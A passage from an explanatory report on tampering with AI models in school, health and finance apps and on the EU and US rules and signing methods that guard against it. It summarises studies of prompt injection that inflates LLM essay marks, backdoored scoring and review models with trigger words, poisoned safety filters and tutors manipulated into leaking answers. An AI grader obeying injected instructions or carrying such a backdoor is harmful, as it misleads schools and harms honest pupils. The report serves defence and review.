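Using one human marker and one model would reduce the gain but might not expose the cheating. In the upper secondary exam, a third person marks an essay if the first two marks differ by more than 30%. A gain of 6.43 points is 24% of the maximum mark, so if the rule refers to the maximum and the two markers otherwise agree, the essay would not go to a third marker and the pupil would still gain about 3 points. The cheating would then be detected only if the human marker noticed the added sentence.

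In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 30 questions across four subjects and 100 real student answers to each question. They assumed that the student knew neither the questions nor the marking instructions in advance, so each attack used the same text for every question. Five language models marked the answers, and the attacks raised the mark 56.9% of the time on average.

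The researchers then tried two defences. One was a warning in the marking instructions. The other was PIGuard, a separate model that looks for hidden instructions. This table gives the share of attacks that still raised the mark when the student added either a hand-written instruction or a long series of fake marking examples:

| Marking model | Hand-written instruction: with warning, with PIGuard | Fake examples: with warning, with PIGuard |
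|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0%, 6.3% | 72.8%, 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3%, 22.2% | 56.3%, 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3%, 0.8% | 40.1%, 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2%, 4.1% | 84.4%, 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 94.9%, 7.0% | 72.7%, 18.2% |

The PIGuard figures are somewhat optimistic because they depend on the school recovering the correct mark for every answer the detector flags. The fake examples also take up a lot of space, so a teacher who opened the answer would probably notice them.

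A student may be able to fool an AI grader without writing any instructions. Ravindran and Choi (2025) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* that duplicating text could fool a model trained to score essays. A detector that looks only for instructions would probably miss this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also manipulated the marking of short answers in *GradingAttack*. However, Li, Filippov and colleagues point out that this study measured only the loss of accuracy, which doesn't show how often a student would get a higher mark.

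These are all adversarial inputs, so checking the model file wouldn't prevent any of them.

### Changes to the marking instructions

Anyone who can edit the marking instructions can affect every pupil's mark at once. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested an edit that a teacher might make, not an attack. They told models to be harsh, to give the lowest mark they could defend for flawed work, and never to give partial credit for a task that didn't run correctly. The models marked a university computer vision exam taken by 570 students.

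Two human markers differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average. With the harsh instructions, 14 of 17 openly available models were wrong by at least 8 points on average, and three of them gave almost everyone zero. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same edit made ten models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had marked that exam too generously before the edit, so the harsher instructions partly corrected them.

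A teacher would quickly notice if a whole class got zeros, but could miss a smaller change. The average error of GPT-5.5, a commercial model, rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points on the first exam. Some pairs of human markers differed by as much as 3.55 points on average, so a teacher checking a few papers might mistake such an increase for ordinary disagreement between markers.

The model's written explanation can help a student appeal a mark. In two of the tests, Habibullah and colleagues found that 20% and 43% of the answers marked zero had explanations that listed partial credit. A student who sees only the mark would miss this contradiction, so it's worth asking whether the app also shows the explanation.

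### Altered scoring models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on altering a model built to mark school work. The closest evidence comes from models that score other kinds of text.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of a model that scores chatbots' answers from 1 to 5. The model then gave higher scores to answers containing a trigger, which could be as simple as a rare word. An attacker with full control of the training data raised the average score of these answers from 1.5 to 4.9. An attacker who could only publish text on the web and hope the developer collected it still raised the scores by 20%.

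If somebody planted a similar backdoor in an essay-marking model, any pupil who knew the trigger word could use it. The trigger would be harder to spot than a hidden instruction, because a stray word looks like a typing mistake.

A trigger can be even less conspicuous if it is a whole sentence. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes a backdoor in a model that reviews research papers, triggered by a bland sentence calling the study an important milestone. The trigger worked up to 56% of the time. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor completely, but the behavior that Souly and colleagues planted faded only slowly under similar training.

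### A false accusation of cheating

Even an unaltered model can wrongly flag honest pupils. The figures for PIGuard imply that it flagged about 0.4% of normal answers in the test with hand-written instructions, assuming equal numbers of normal and manipulated answers. At that rate, it would flag about 30 honest pupils in an exam the size of Estonia's. If 20 other pupils had added instructions, it would catch about 19, so roughly three in five of the pupils it flagged would be innocent.

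Someone could deliberately alter a detector to do this, for example by making it flag any essay that mentions a particular village. Exam supervision software has a similar weakness, although it usually analyses video of the pupil instead of text. An attacker could alter its model to flag a certain pupil or ignore anyone with a certain object on their desk. The experiments on marking don't show how well this would work.

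The accused pupil would know the accusation was false but might have no way to prove it. The best evidence is the original answer or recording, so the school should keep it and have a person examine it before deciding anything. As with eye screening, staff should also check a sample of the recordings that the model didn't flag, in case any show cheating.

### False or unsafe content shown to a child

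An experiment suggests that learners are poor at noticing false information from a chatbot tutor. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a statistics chatbot after planting errors in some of its answers, so the situation resembles one in which somebody has altered the tutor.

The 177 participants, who were college students and adults, could use a textbook and search the web, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems. They still had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They answered 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for people who saw no errors.

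Learners' reports can expose a planted error only if someone reads them, and a report is much more likely if many learners see the error. If 30 learners each have an independent 15% chance of reporting the same error, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.85³⁰, or about 99%. An error that appears only after a trigger might reach a single learner, which would reduce the chance of a report to 15%.

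*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a less worrying result from 252 learners who received feedback on 12 maths problems. The learners found the feedback less useful when it contained more errors, but their learning gains didn't show the same decline. The harm may therefore depend on the subject and the kind of error the tutor makes.

Children may be less likely than adults to report errors. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) worked with 115 children aged 8 to 18 who built their own chatbots. Some of the younger children deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what the children intended. This is a good reason not to rely on children to report a faulty tutor, although it doesn't measure how many errors they notice.

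Having an adult check each message is much safer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by an unaltered AI tutor. The tutors found five with factual errors and none with harmful content. Tutors checking every message would probably notice if an altered model began to make many more mistakes, but most homework apps have no one doing this.

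Pupils can also manipulate an AI tutor that no one has tampered with. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), an AI agent trained to play a manipulative student raised the rate at which one tutor gave away answers from 14.2% to 81.9%. A pupil who does this mostly harms their own learning, unless the answers count towards a mark.

An altered content filter could be more dangerous. After Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of a general safety filter's training data, the filter classified most of the toxic prompts as harmless. The paper gives the rate as 89% in one place and 82.9% in another.

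### England's product safety standards

Schools in England can use the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, when choosing a product. The standards come closer to requiring model integrity than the US privacy laws do. They say that products should have robust measures against unauthorised changes that could "reprogram the product's functionalities". They also say that suppliers should test new versions or models before release and protect products against adversarial attacks.

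These provisions would cover someone replacing a marking model or rewriting its instructions. But the security standards don't mention poisoned training data or backdoors, and they don't specify any tests, so a supplier could reasonably claim to meet them without having looked for hidden behaviour.

The Department for Education's standards apply only to generative AI, so they may not cover an exam supervision model that classifies video or an attendance app that recognises faces. The standard on logging prompts and responses is for products that learners use, so a marking tool used only by teachers might not keep the records a pupil would need for an appeal. The Department also expects suppliers to have a formal complaints process, but this is for safety problems with the software, not for disputed marks.

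In January 2026, a minister described the standards as safeguards that developers "must meet" (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2026). But most of the standards are worded as things products "should" do, so a school that wants to enforce them should include them in its contract. Suppliers may soon have clearer guidance, because the department is collecting examples of what the standards mean in practice with the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* team.

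### US rules on pupil records and children's data

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to US schools that receive federal education funding. It limits whom a school can share pupils' records with, including its app suppliers. It doesn't require a supplier to show that its model is unaltered.

FERPA also lets parents, and students who are 18 or in college, inspect the student's records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing. This procedure would help if someone had typed 58 instead of 85, but it isn't meant for challenging the judgement behind a mark. If an altered model gave the 58 and the school recorded it correctly, the student would probably have to use the school's own appeals process.

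The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers companies that collect personal information online from children under 13. These companies generally need a parent's consent, although a school can sometimes give it on the parents' behalf if the company uses the information only for education. Under the current rules, companies must also have a written security programme and protect the "integrity" of children's personal information. This integrity requirement covers the child's data, such as a name or voice recording, but not the model that uses it.

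A supplier can therefore comply with both laws and still be unable to say which model marked a pupil's work. A school can use its contract to require the supplier to record the model version and instructions used for each mark, and to give notice before changing either.

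## Rules that apply across sectors and what they leave out

Schools in the EU have to rely on their contracts for now, but from December 2027 the EU AI Act will require suppliers of new marking and credit-scoring models to protect those models against data poisoning. The Act's strictest duties don't cover most face logins or fraud-detection models. Broader laws on software security and faulty products apply to these instead, but those laws rarely mention models.

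### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets its main security duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the supplier must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, such as extracting private training data from the model. In model poisoning, someone manipulates a pre-trained component that the developer uses in training, such as a public image model.

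"Model poisoning" here covers only tampering with components used in training. Replacing the finished model on a phone would therefore fall only under the general duty to resist alteration. That duty may not cover an employee who misuses their access, as happened with Grok's instructions, because an employee isn't obviously a "third party".

The words "where appropriate" leave a lot to the supplier's judgement. Article 15 doesn't name a test for backdoors or say how thorough a search must be. A developer who bought training data from a reputable company might decide that no search was necessary. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph that requires this doesn't mention cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025), a legal and technical analysis intended partly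 to inform the standards, also found shortcomings in these provisions.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life, so a reviewer has good grounds to ask for test results from the compressed file that users receive. The supplier must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. For a mole app, a reviewer may want to ask whether this includes the detection rate for melanoma, since an app can have high overall accuracy and still miss cancers.

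### Which apps count as high-risk

The Act has two routes into the high-risk class. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring. The other route, through Annex I, is for AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment. The apps in the preceding sections divide as follows:

- **Face authentication** usually isn't high-risk. Annex III excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* shows. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account as examples outside the class.
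- **Credit scoring** of individuals is high-risk, but fraud detection isn't, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page adds that a tool helping applicants to complete a credit form falls outside the class, while one that prices life insurance for individuals falls inside.
- **Health apps** are high-risk if they are medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. That would include a mole checker in class IIa or above, but not a step counter. Some emergency tools also count, such as a chatbot that ranks mental health crises by urgency without making a diagnosis.
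- **Education apps** are high-risk if they decide admissions, assess learning, judge what level of education someone should receive or monitor exams, as summarised in INNOQ's *Annex III — High-Risk AI Systems referred to in Article 6(2)*. A tutor that only answers questions probably isn't, but one that also grades the pupil might be.

A single app can contain some models that are high-risk and others that are not. In an exam app, the model that monitors for cheating is high-risk, but according to the Commission, the face check that confirms the pupil's identity is not. A supplier who says its app "complies with the AI Act" should therefore say which of its models had to meet Article 15.

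Suppliers can also exempt an Annex III system if it does only a narrow task and doesn't pose a significant risk. The Commission's examples include software that translates benefit applications. The supplier must document its assessment before release and register the system. National authorities can ask for the assessment, and reviewers should too.

These examples are not final. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). It doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains.

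Article 15 doesn't apply directly to AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles that need type approval. EU lawmakers expect to add equivalent requirements to the vehicle rules later.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on how it could affect people's safety and rights, not on how easily someone could tamper with it. A bank that accepts a face-match result from a phone may be far more exposed to tampering than a lender that keeps its credit model on its own server, but only the lender's model must meet Article 15.

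### When the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which cover marking and credit models, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which include medical devices. The lawmakers said the main reasons were delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

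Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A marking app released in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 15 for years. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include apps for state schools, must still comply by 2 August 2030. A reviewer should ask when the app first went on sale and what the supplier has changed since, though it isn't obvious whether retraining a model would count as a significant change.

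By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give protection equivalent to the AI Act's, and medical device suppliers may then be able to skip the matching parts of the Act. The Medical Device Regulation doesn't mention data poisoning, so it would be hard to justify dropping the part of Article 15 that covers it.

A supplier that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. In October 2026 the Commission announced that it had listed EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 covers a company's quality management processes for high-risk AI. No harmonised standard for Article 15 appears to have been listed yet, so suppliers have little official guidance on what counts as an adequate defence against poisoning.

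Outsiders may also find it hard to see how the standards are being developed. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters more than usual here because suppliers of most Annex III systems, including marking and credit models, will assess their own compliance.

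### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers many apps that the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. It applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that connect to a device or network. This would normally cover an installed phone app, including the model file inside it.

The Act also covers remote processing, such as a model on a server, if the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design, and the app can't perform one of its functions without that processing. A mole app's own classifier would meet this test. A general chatbot model that the developer rents from another company may not, so the developer should be able to say how it classified each model.

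Under the Act, the manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and protect its data, programs and settings from unauthorised changes. It must also check third-party components, list the product's software components, test its security regularly and supply security updates. These duties give a reviewer a strong basis for asking whether an app would detect a replaced model. They help less with tracing the model's history, because the Act doesn't require the component list to include training data.

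Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. It covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users and tell them how to reduce the risk.

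The reporting duty also covers apps already on the market. It continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). Most of the other duties will apply to an app released before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it later.

The authorities might never learn of a backdoor found in a laboratory. According to Sorena's *Reporting obligations*, a summary based on the Act and the Commission's answers to common questions, good-faith testing doesn't trigger a mandatory report unless there is reliable evidence of malicious exploitation. If researchers repeated the DeepPayload survey today, the developers of the altered apps wouldn't have to report the results. This is reasonable for a flaw that nobody has used, but evidence of a backdoor's use can be very hard to find.

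The Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device and vehicle-approval laws. It therefore applies to a wellness app but not to a mole checker that is a medical device. It also excludes a car's built-in sign recognition, but it probably covers a sign-reading app on the driver's phone. If so, the app's developer has a security duty that the vehicle rules don't impose. Faegre Drinker's *September 2026 EU Compliance Deadlines for Connected Product Manufacturers* advises companies to analyse medical and motor-vehicle products separately, which is sensible for a developer that sells both a wellness app and a medical one.

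The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap for high-risk AI. If a credit-scoring app meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires, the law treats the app as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A declaration that covered only ordinary software flaws could let a manufacturer avoid the hardest part of Article 15, so a reviewer should ask for the risk assessment behind the declaration and check that it deals with poisoned data and pre-trained models.

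Guidance on the EU Cyber Resilience Act is still coming out. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The first standard supporting the Act followed on 18 November, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### The Product Liability Directive

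The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a faulty product harms someone. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive covers only some kinds of harm: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property and the loss of private data. A patient whose cancer spread because of an altered mole app could claim, and so could a driver injured after an altered app hid a stop sign. A customer who lost money to fraud couldn't claim for that loss under the Directive, nor could a pupil who lost a university place.

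A company can't reduce its liability just because an attacker also contributed to the damage. It can also be liable if it failed to provide a security update needed to keep the product safe. But the patient still has to show that the product was defective. If a criminal rebuilt the app and persuaded the patient to install it, the developer could argue that the altered app wasn't its product. The patient might have a stronger case if the original app had accepted a replaced model through its own download system.

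The Directive makes such a case easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. These provisions give developers a good reason to keep approved copies of their models, although the Directive doesn't require them to.

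### ETSI's baseline and NIST's profile

The most detailed requirements are voluntary. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, covers AI systems in any sector. EVS, the Estonian standards organisation, lists no linked EU directive or regulation on its page for the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as NIST's identity guidelines do.

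ETSI requires companies to keep an inventory of their AI assets and control their versions. Developers must publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they share. A hash is a short value calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so recipients can use it to check their copy. But ETSI doesn't specifically require an app to repeat this check whenever it loads the model.

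The standard also deals with poisoned public data, which ETSI says people are likely to discover only after training, "if at all". Developers must therefore document where they got public data and how they used it, and should record at least the source and the date and time they obtained it. If somebody later reports a poisoned web page, the developer can find out whether the training data included it.

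The ETSI standard requires a security assessment before release. Companies that use somebody else's released model must also rerun the model's evaluations, which would catch a crude alteration but probably not a backdoor. The standard recommends independent security testers with relevant skills but does not call for them to search for planted behaviour.

After release, companies should monitor the model for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour and analyse their logs for signs of problems such as data poisoning. They should also log changes to a language model's instructions, which would help to investigate an incident like the one with Grok. The duty to tell users about changes is firmer, and the company operating the system must notify them before it updates a model and explain security updates clearly. Few of the sector rules include anything similar.

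NIST's Cyber AI Profile is a voluntary US guide that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, so a supplier that cites the profile should say which version it used. The profile's three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A bank could follow the second part by using AI to detect intruders without doing anything to protect its fraud model.

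The framework sets out outcomes to aim for, not specific controls. These include keeping inventories of software and data, checking that software is authentic before using it, protecting the integrity of stored data, and monitoring systems for signs of attack. Applied to a model file, they would cover most of a reviewer's questions about storage and replacement. None of the framework's general outcomes specifically covers finding hidden behaviour in a model.

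### What the app stores require

Apple and Google review apps before distributing them. Their rules bind developers by contract, although they aren't law. The rules on what an app downloads after review mostly concern code.

Apple's review guidelines forbid apps from downloading code that introduces or changes features. They don't ban model downloads as such, and Apple's developer documentation explains how to download a model and prepare it on the user's device. If a mole-checking app downloaded a new model and began diagnosing rashes, Apple might well object to the new feature. A replacement model that still checked moles but missed some melanomas would be much less likely to break the rule.

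Apps on Google Play may not download executable code from anywhere else. Google's examples of such code don't include typical model files, so developers can usually deliver them from another server instead of through Google's own system for on-device models.

Apple reviews medical apps more closely and expects developers to disclose the data and methods behind claims about the accuracy of health measurements. This could expose a poor model, but it wouldn't show whether the model on a user's phone a year later was the one the claims were based on. Neither store appears to require developers to sign a separately downloaded model, test it for backdoors or report when it changes, so a store listing is weak evidence about any model downloaded after the review.

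### Five duties compared

The table compares what each set of rules requires, whether or not the text mentions models by name.

| Rules and status | Know the model's origin | Protect the file | Test for planted behaviour | Detect later change | Tell users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses: binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly: records of where the training data came from | Yes, through the general duty to resist alteration | Partly: measures against poisoning "where appropriate" | Partly: monitoring after release, but no set check of the file | Partly: accuracy and known risks, mainly for the organisation using the system |
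| Cyber Resilience Act: binding, mostly from December 2027 | Partly: software components, but not training data | Yes, as part of the product's data and programs | No, only general security tests | Partly: the product must report corrupted data or programs | Yes, about exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| Product Liability Directive: binding for products sold after 9 December 2026 | No direct duty | No direct duty, but weak security may count as a defect | No direct duty | No direct duty, but missing security updates can create liability | No direct duty |
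| ETSI EN 304 223: voluntary | Yes, including sources of public training data | Yes, including published hashes | No, only security tests and repeated evaluations | Recommended | Yes, before model updates and about security updates |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile: voluntary | Yes, through inventories and supplier checks | Yes | No specific outcome in the underlying framework | Yes, through monitoring | Partly: notices about incidents |
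| Apple's review guidelines: binding by contract | No | No specific rule for downloaded models | No | No | Only the size of a download needed at first launch |
| Google Play policies: binding by contract | No | No specific rule for downloaded models | No | No | No specific rule for model changes |

The largest gap is testing for planted behaviour. Article 15 comes closest to requiring it, but the duty is conditional, doesn't apply yet and doesn't cover most face logins or fraud models. None of the other sets of rules in the table requires developers to look for backdoors.

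The duty covering a model's origin is the next weakest, particularly for models that developers download for free. Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. The Act exempts anyone who publishes components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A small public image model, like those in many apps, would normally qualify for the exemption. Its publisher would then not have to give the developer any information, so the developer may be unable to trace the training data.

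The rules cover protection against replacement much better, at least on paper, although a company's monitoring may not reach the copies on users' phones. They also contain little about individual answers, and none clearly requires an app to show a patient or pupil which version of a model produced a result. Without that information, it's difficult to tell who received wrong answers after a compromise.

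The Cyber Resilience Act excludes a car's built-in sign recognition, and Article 15 doesn't apply to it directly. For now, the UN vehicle rules are the main ones that cover it, and they don't mention models or training data either.

### Whether models need duties of their own

A developer could build a mole-checking app by adapting a public model that already contained a backdoor. The developer might sign the model file, list the app's software components, hire specialists to try to break in and publish an honest accuracy figure. These are good practices and might satisfy a regulator applying only general security rules, but the app would still call a melanoma benign whenever the backdoor's trigger appeared. A specific duty would force developers to ask where the model came from and what their tests could have missed.

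Evidence from released apps also supports specific duties. Many apps in the DeepPayload survey ran with an altered model, even though checking a file for changes was already a familiar technique. Developers evidently didn't always think of the model as something to protect. A rule that mentioned the model file would make them less likely to overlook it.

General duties arguably already cover models. A law that requires a manufacturer to protect an app's data and programs must include the model, because a model can only be data or a program. Under a recital to the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, suppliers should take suitable security measures that also consider the underlying computer systems. General wording also lasts longer. If a law named today's detection methods, developers could end up paying for tests that attackers had learned to evade, and a certificate based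 on those tests might give people too much confidence. Ma and colleagues found in their compression experiments that existing methods can already miss an active backdoor.

This reply is convincing for replaced files, where the general duty is clear and the developer can choose from well-understood protections. It is weaker for planted behaviour, because "secure" normally means that outsiders can't get in, and a developer can meet that standard while shipping a model that was compromised before the developer received it.

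The objection to naming particular tests is also sound, but regulators could impose specific duties without naming any. They could require a developer to record where each important model came from, keep a copy of the approved file, check that the app loads that file, and state which tests for hidden behaviour it ran and what they couldn't detect. The first three cost little compared with training a model. The fourth would stop a supplier from presenting an ordinary accuracy test as evidence that nobody had tampered with the model, though it wouldn't prove that the model was clean. Until the law requires these four things, a bank, clinic or school can ask for them in its contract.

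## Protecting the model file from change

The methods for protecting a model file come from ordinary software security, but they protect users only if the attacker can't change both the model and the check on it.

### Recording the model's origin

The record should start when the developer downloads or trains the model. It should include the source, the exact version, the date, the training data if the developer knows it, and the file's hash.

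Public sites often don't say which model or dataset a model came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% had a label naming the model they were based on, and 7.1% had one naming a training dataset. A missing base model isn't always a gap in the record, because developers train some models from scratch, but a missing training dataset nearly always is. Even a complete label is only the uploader's claim, and a dishonest uploader can falsely name a respectable source.

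### Checking a file's hash

The hash serves as the file's fingerprint. Real apps calculate it with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. A toy version is enough to show how the check works. Multiply each value in the file by its position, then add the results:

- The approved file is (4, 1, 7), so its hash is 1×4 + 2×1 + 3×7 = 27.
- An attacker changes the middle value to 2. The hash becomes 1×4 + 2×2 + 3×7 = 29, which doesn't match.

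The toy version would be useless in practice because an attacker can easily find another file with the same hash, such as (6, 0, 7), which also gives 27. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a file with SHA-256.

The check also needs a trustworthy copy of the approved hash to compare against. Suppose the developer puts this reference in the app's package, next to the model:

| What the attacker changes | Hash of the model | Reference | What the app does |
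|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 27 | Runs the approved model |
| Only the model | 29 | 27 | Refuses to run |
| The model and the reference in the package | 29 | 29 | Runs the altered model |
| The model, when the reference is on the developer's server | 29 | 27 | Refuses to run, if the check is still there |

An attacker who rebuilds the whole package can replace the reference as easily as the model, so the developer has to keep the reference somewhere else. The attacker can also delete the comparison from the app's code, so the comparison also has to run outside the package, for example in the operating system, in protected hardware or on a server.

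A check inside the app is still useful when the attacker can't rebuild the app. For example, if someone tampers with a model during download, the genuine app can compare the file with a reference in its own package and reject it.

### Signing the approved model

With a digital signature, the developer doesn't have to deliver every new hash separately. The developer signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the company, and the app checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who has the public key can't use it to sign an altered model.

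The main standard for protecting model files from change is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing tool lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, then signs the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to change or repackage the model. Companies can sign with their existing keys and certificates, or with a service called Sigstore that ties the signature to the signer's online identity.

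The list should include the supporting files, because otherwise an attacker could swap a mole classifier's labels without breaking the signature. Language models have a similar weakness in their templates, which arrange the instructions and the user's question before the model receives them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files. The usual practice of signing only some components doesn't prevent it. Signing every component and checking the signatures when the model runs would, but according to the paper, developers rarely do this with models from open sharing sites.

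### How widely developers use model signing

Signing was very rare a few years ago. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. It counted signatures made with an older method that identifies who made each change, so the figure doesn't measure use of OMS.

The OMS tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025, according to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues' *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). The chip company NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also tried automatic signing, which OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes as an experiment with a prototype. There appears to be no recent count of signed models across the large sharing sites.

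A signature reveals changes to a model file only if someone checks it. To check a model from NVIDIA's catalogue, users have to download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and run a separate tool. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) gives guidance to companies that use models as well as those that produce them, which is sensible because producers may not sign their models and users may not check the signatures.

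People may also run a different file from the one that was signed. Publishers often sign a full-size model, and somebody else compresses it for phones or home computers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed language models in the GGUF format. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file, because none described the software environment in full. Getting the same file would show that nobody had slipped in a change.

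Liu and Tsai's further tests suggest that better records would solve much of this problem. They tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories using only the published details, and failed. After they worked out the missing settings, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. A developer who compresses a model should therefore sign the compressed file and record the settings. The reviewer can then ask another team to repeat the compression.

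### Checking the model each time it loads

Phones already check some signatures, but the protection depends on how the model arrives.

On Android, the developer signs the app's package, and the phone verifies the signature when it installs the app. Android's *APK signature scheme v2* says the signature protects the contents of the files in the package, which would include a model, so changing one weight breaks the signature.

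Apple requires a signature from an Apple-issued certificate on all executable code, according to its *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. A model is normally data, not executable code, but the signature can cover it too. Mintlify's technical guide *Code Signing* explains that a full check of an app compares its resources, which would include a model shipped with the app, with a list of hashes. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* describes checks of executable code while an app is running, but these don't recheck the model every time it loads.

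Neither app signature covers a model that the app downloads later from a separate server. Apple's *compileModel(at:)* documentation shows two lines of code that prepare and load a downloaded model. Neither line checks who made the file, so the developer has to add that check.

| How the model arrives | What the app's signature covers | What the developer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the Android or Apple app | The model as well as the code | A defence against rebuilt apps |
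| Through Google Play after installation | The app, but not necessarily the later file | A check when the app opens the file |
| From the developer's own server | Only the app | A signature check after the download and at every load |

An app that checks the model file only right after download would miss a later replacement. Huang and colleagues note in their survey that protection has to cover every form the model takes on the device, including the copy the app loads into memory. The safest method is to read the file into memory once, check those bytes and run the model from them. If the app checks the file and then opens it again, an attacker with enough access could swap it in between.

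A valid signature doesn't show that the model is the latest one. An attacker could replace a medical app's current mole classifier with a version the developer signed last year and then withdrew because it missed melanomas. To prevent this, the app can accept only a model file with a particular hash, or refuse any version older than the one it last used.

Servers have the same problems on a larger scale. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers. KServe commonly downloads the model each time a new copy of the service starts, and checking the model's signature at that point is still manual. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check the hash and signature automatically, but the proposal was still under review when the paper appeared.

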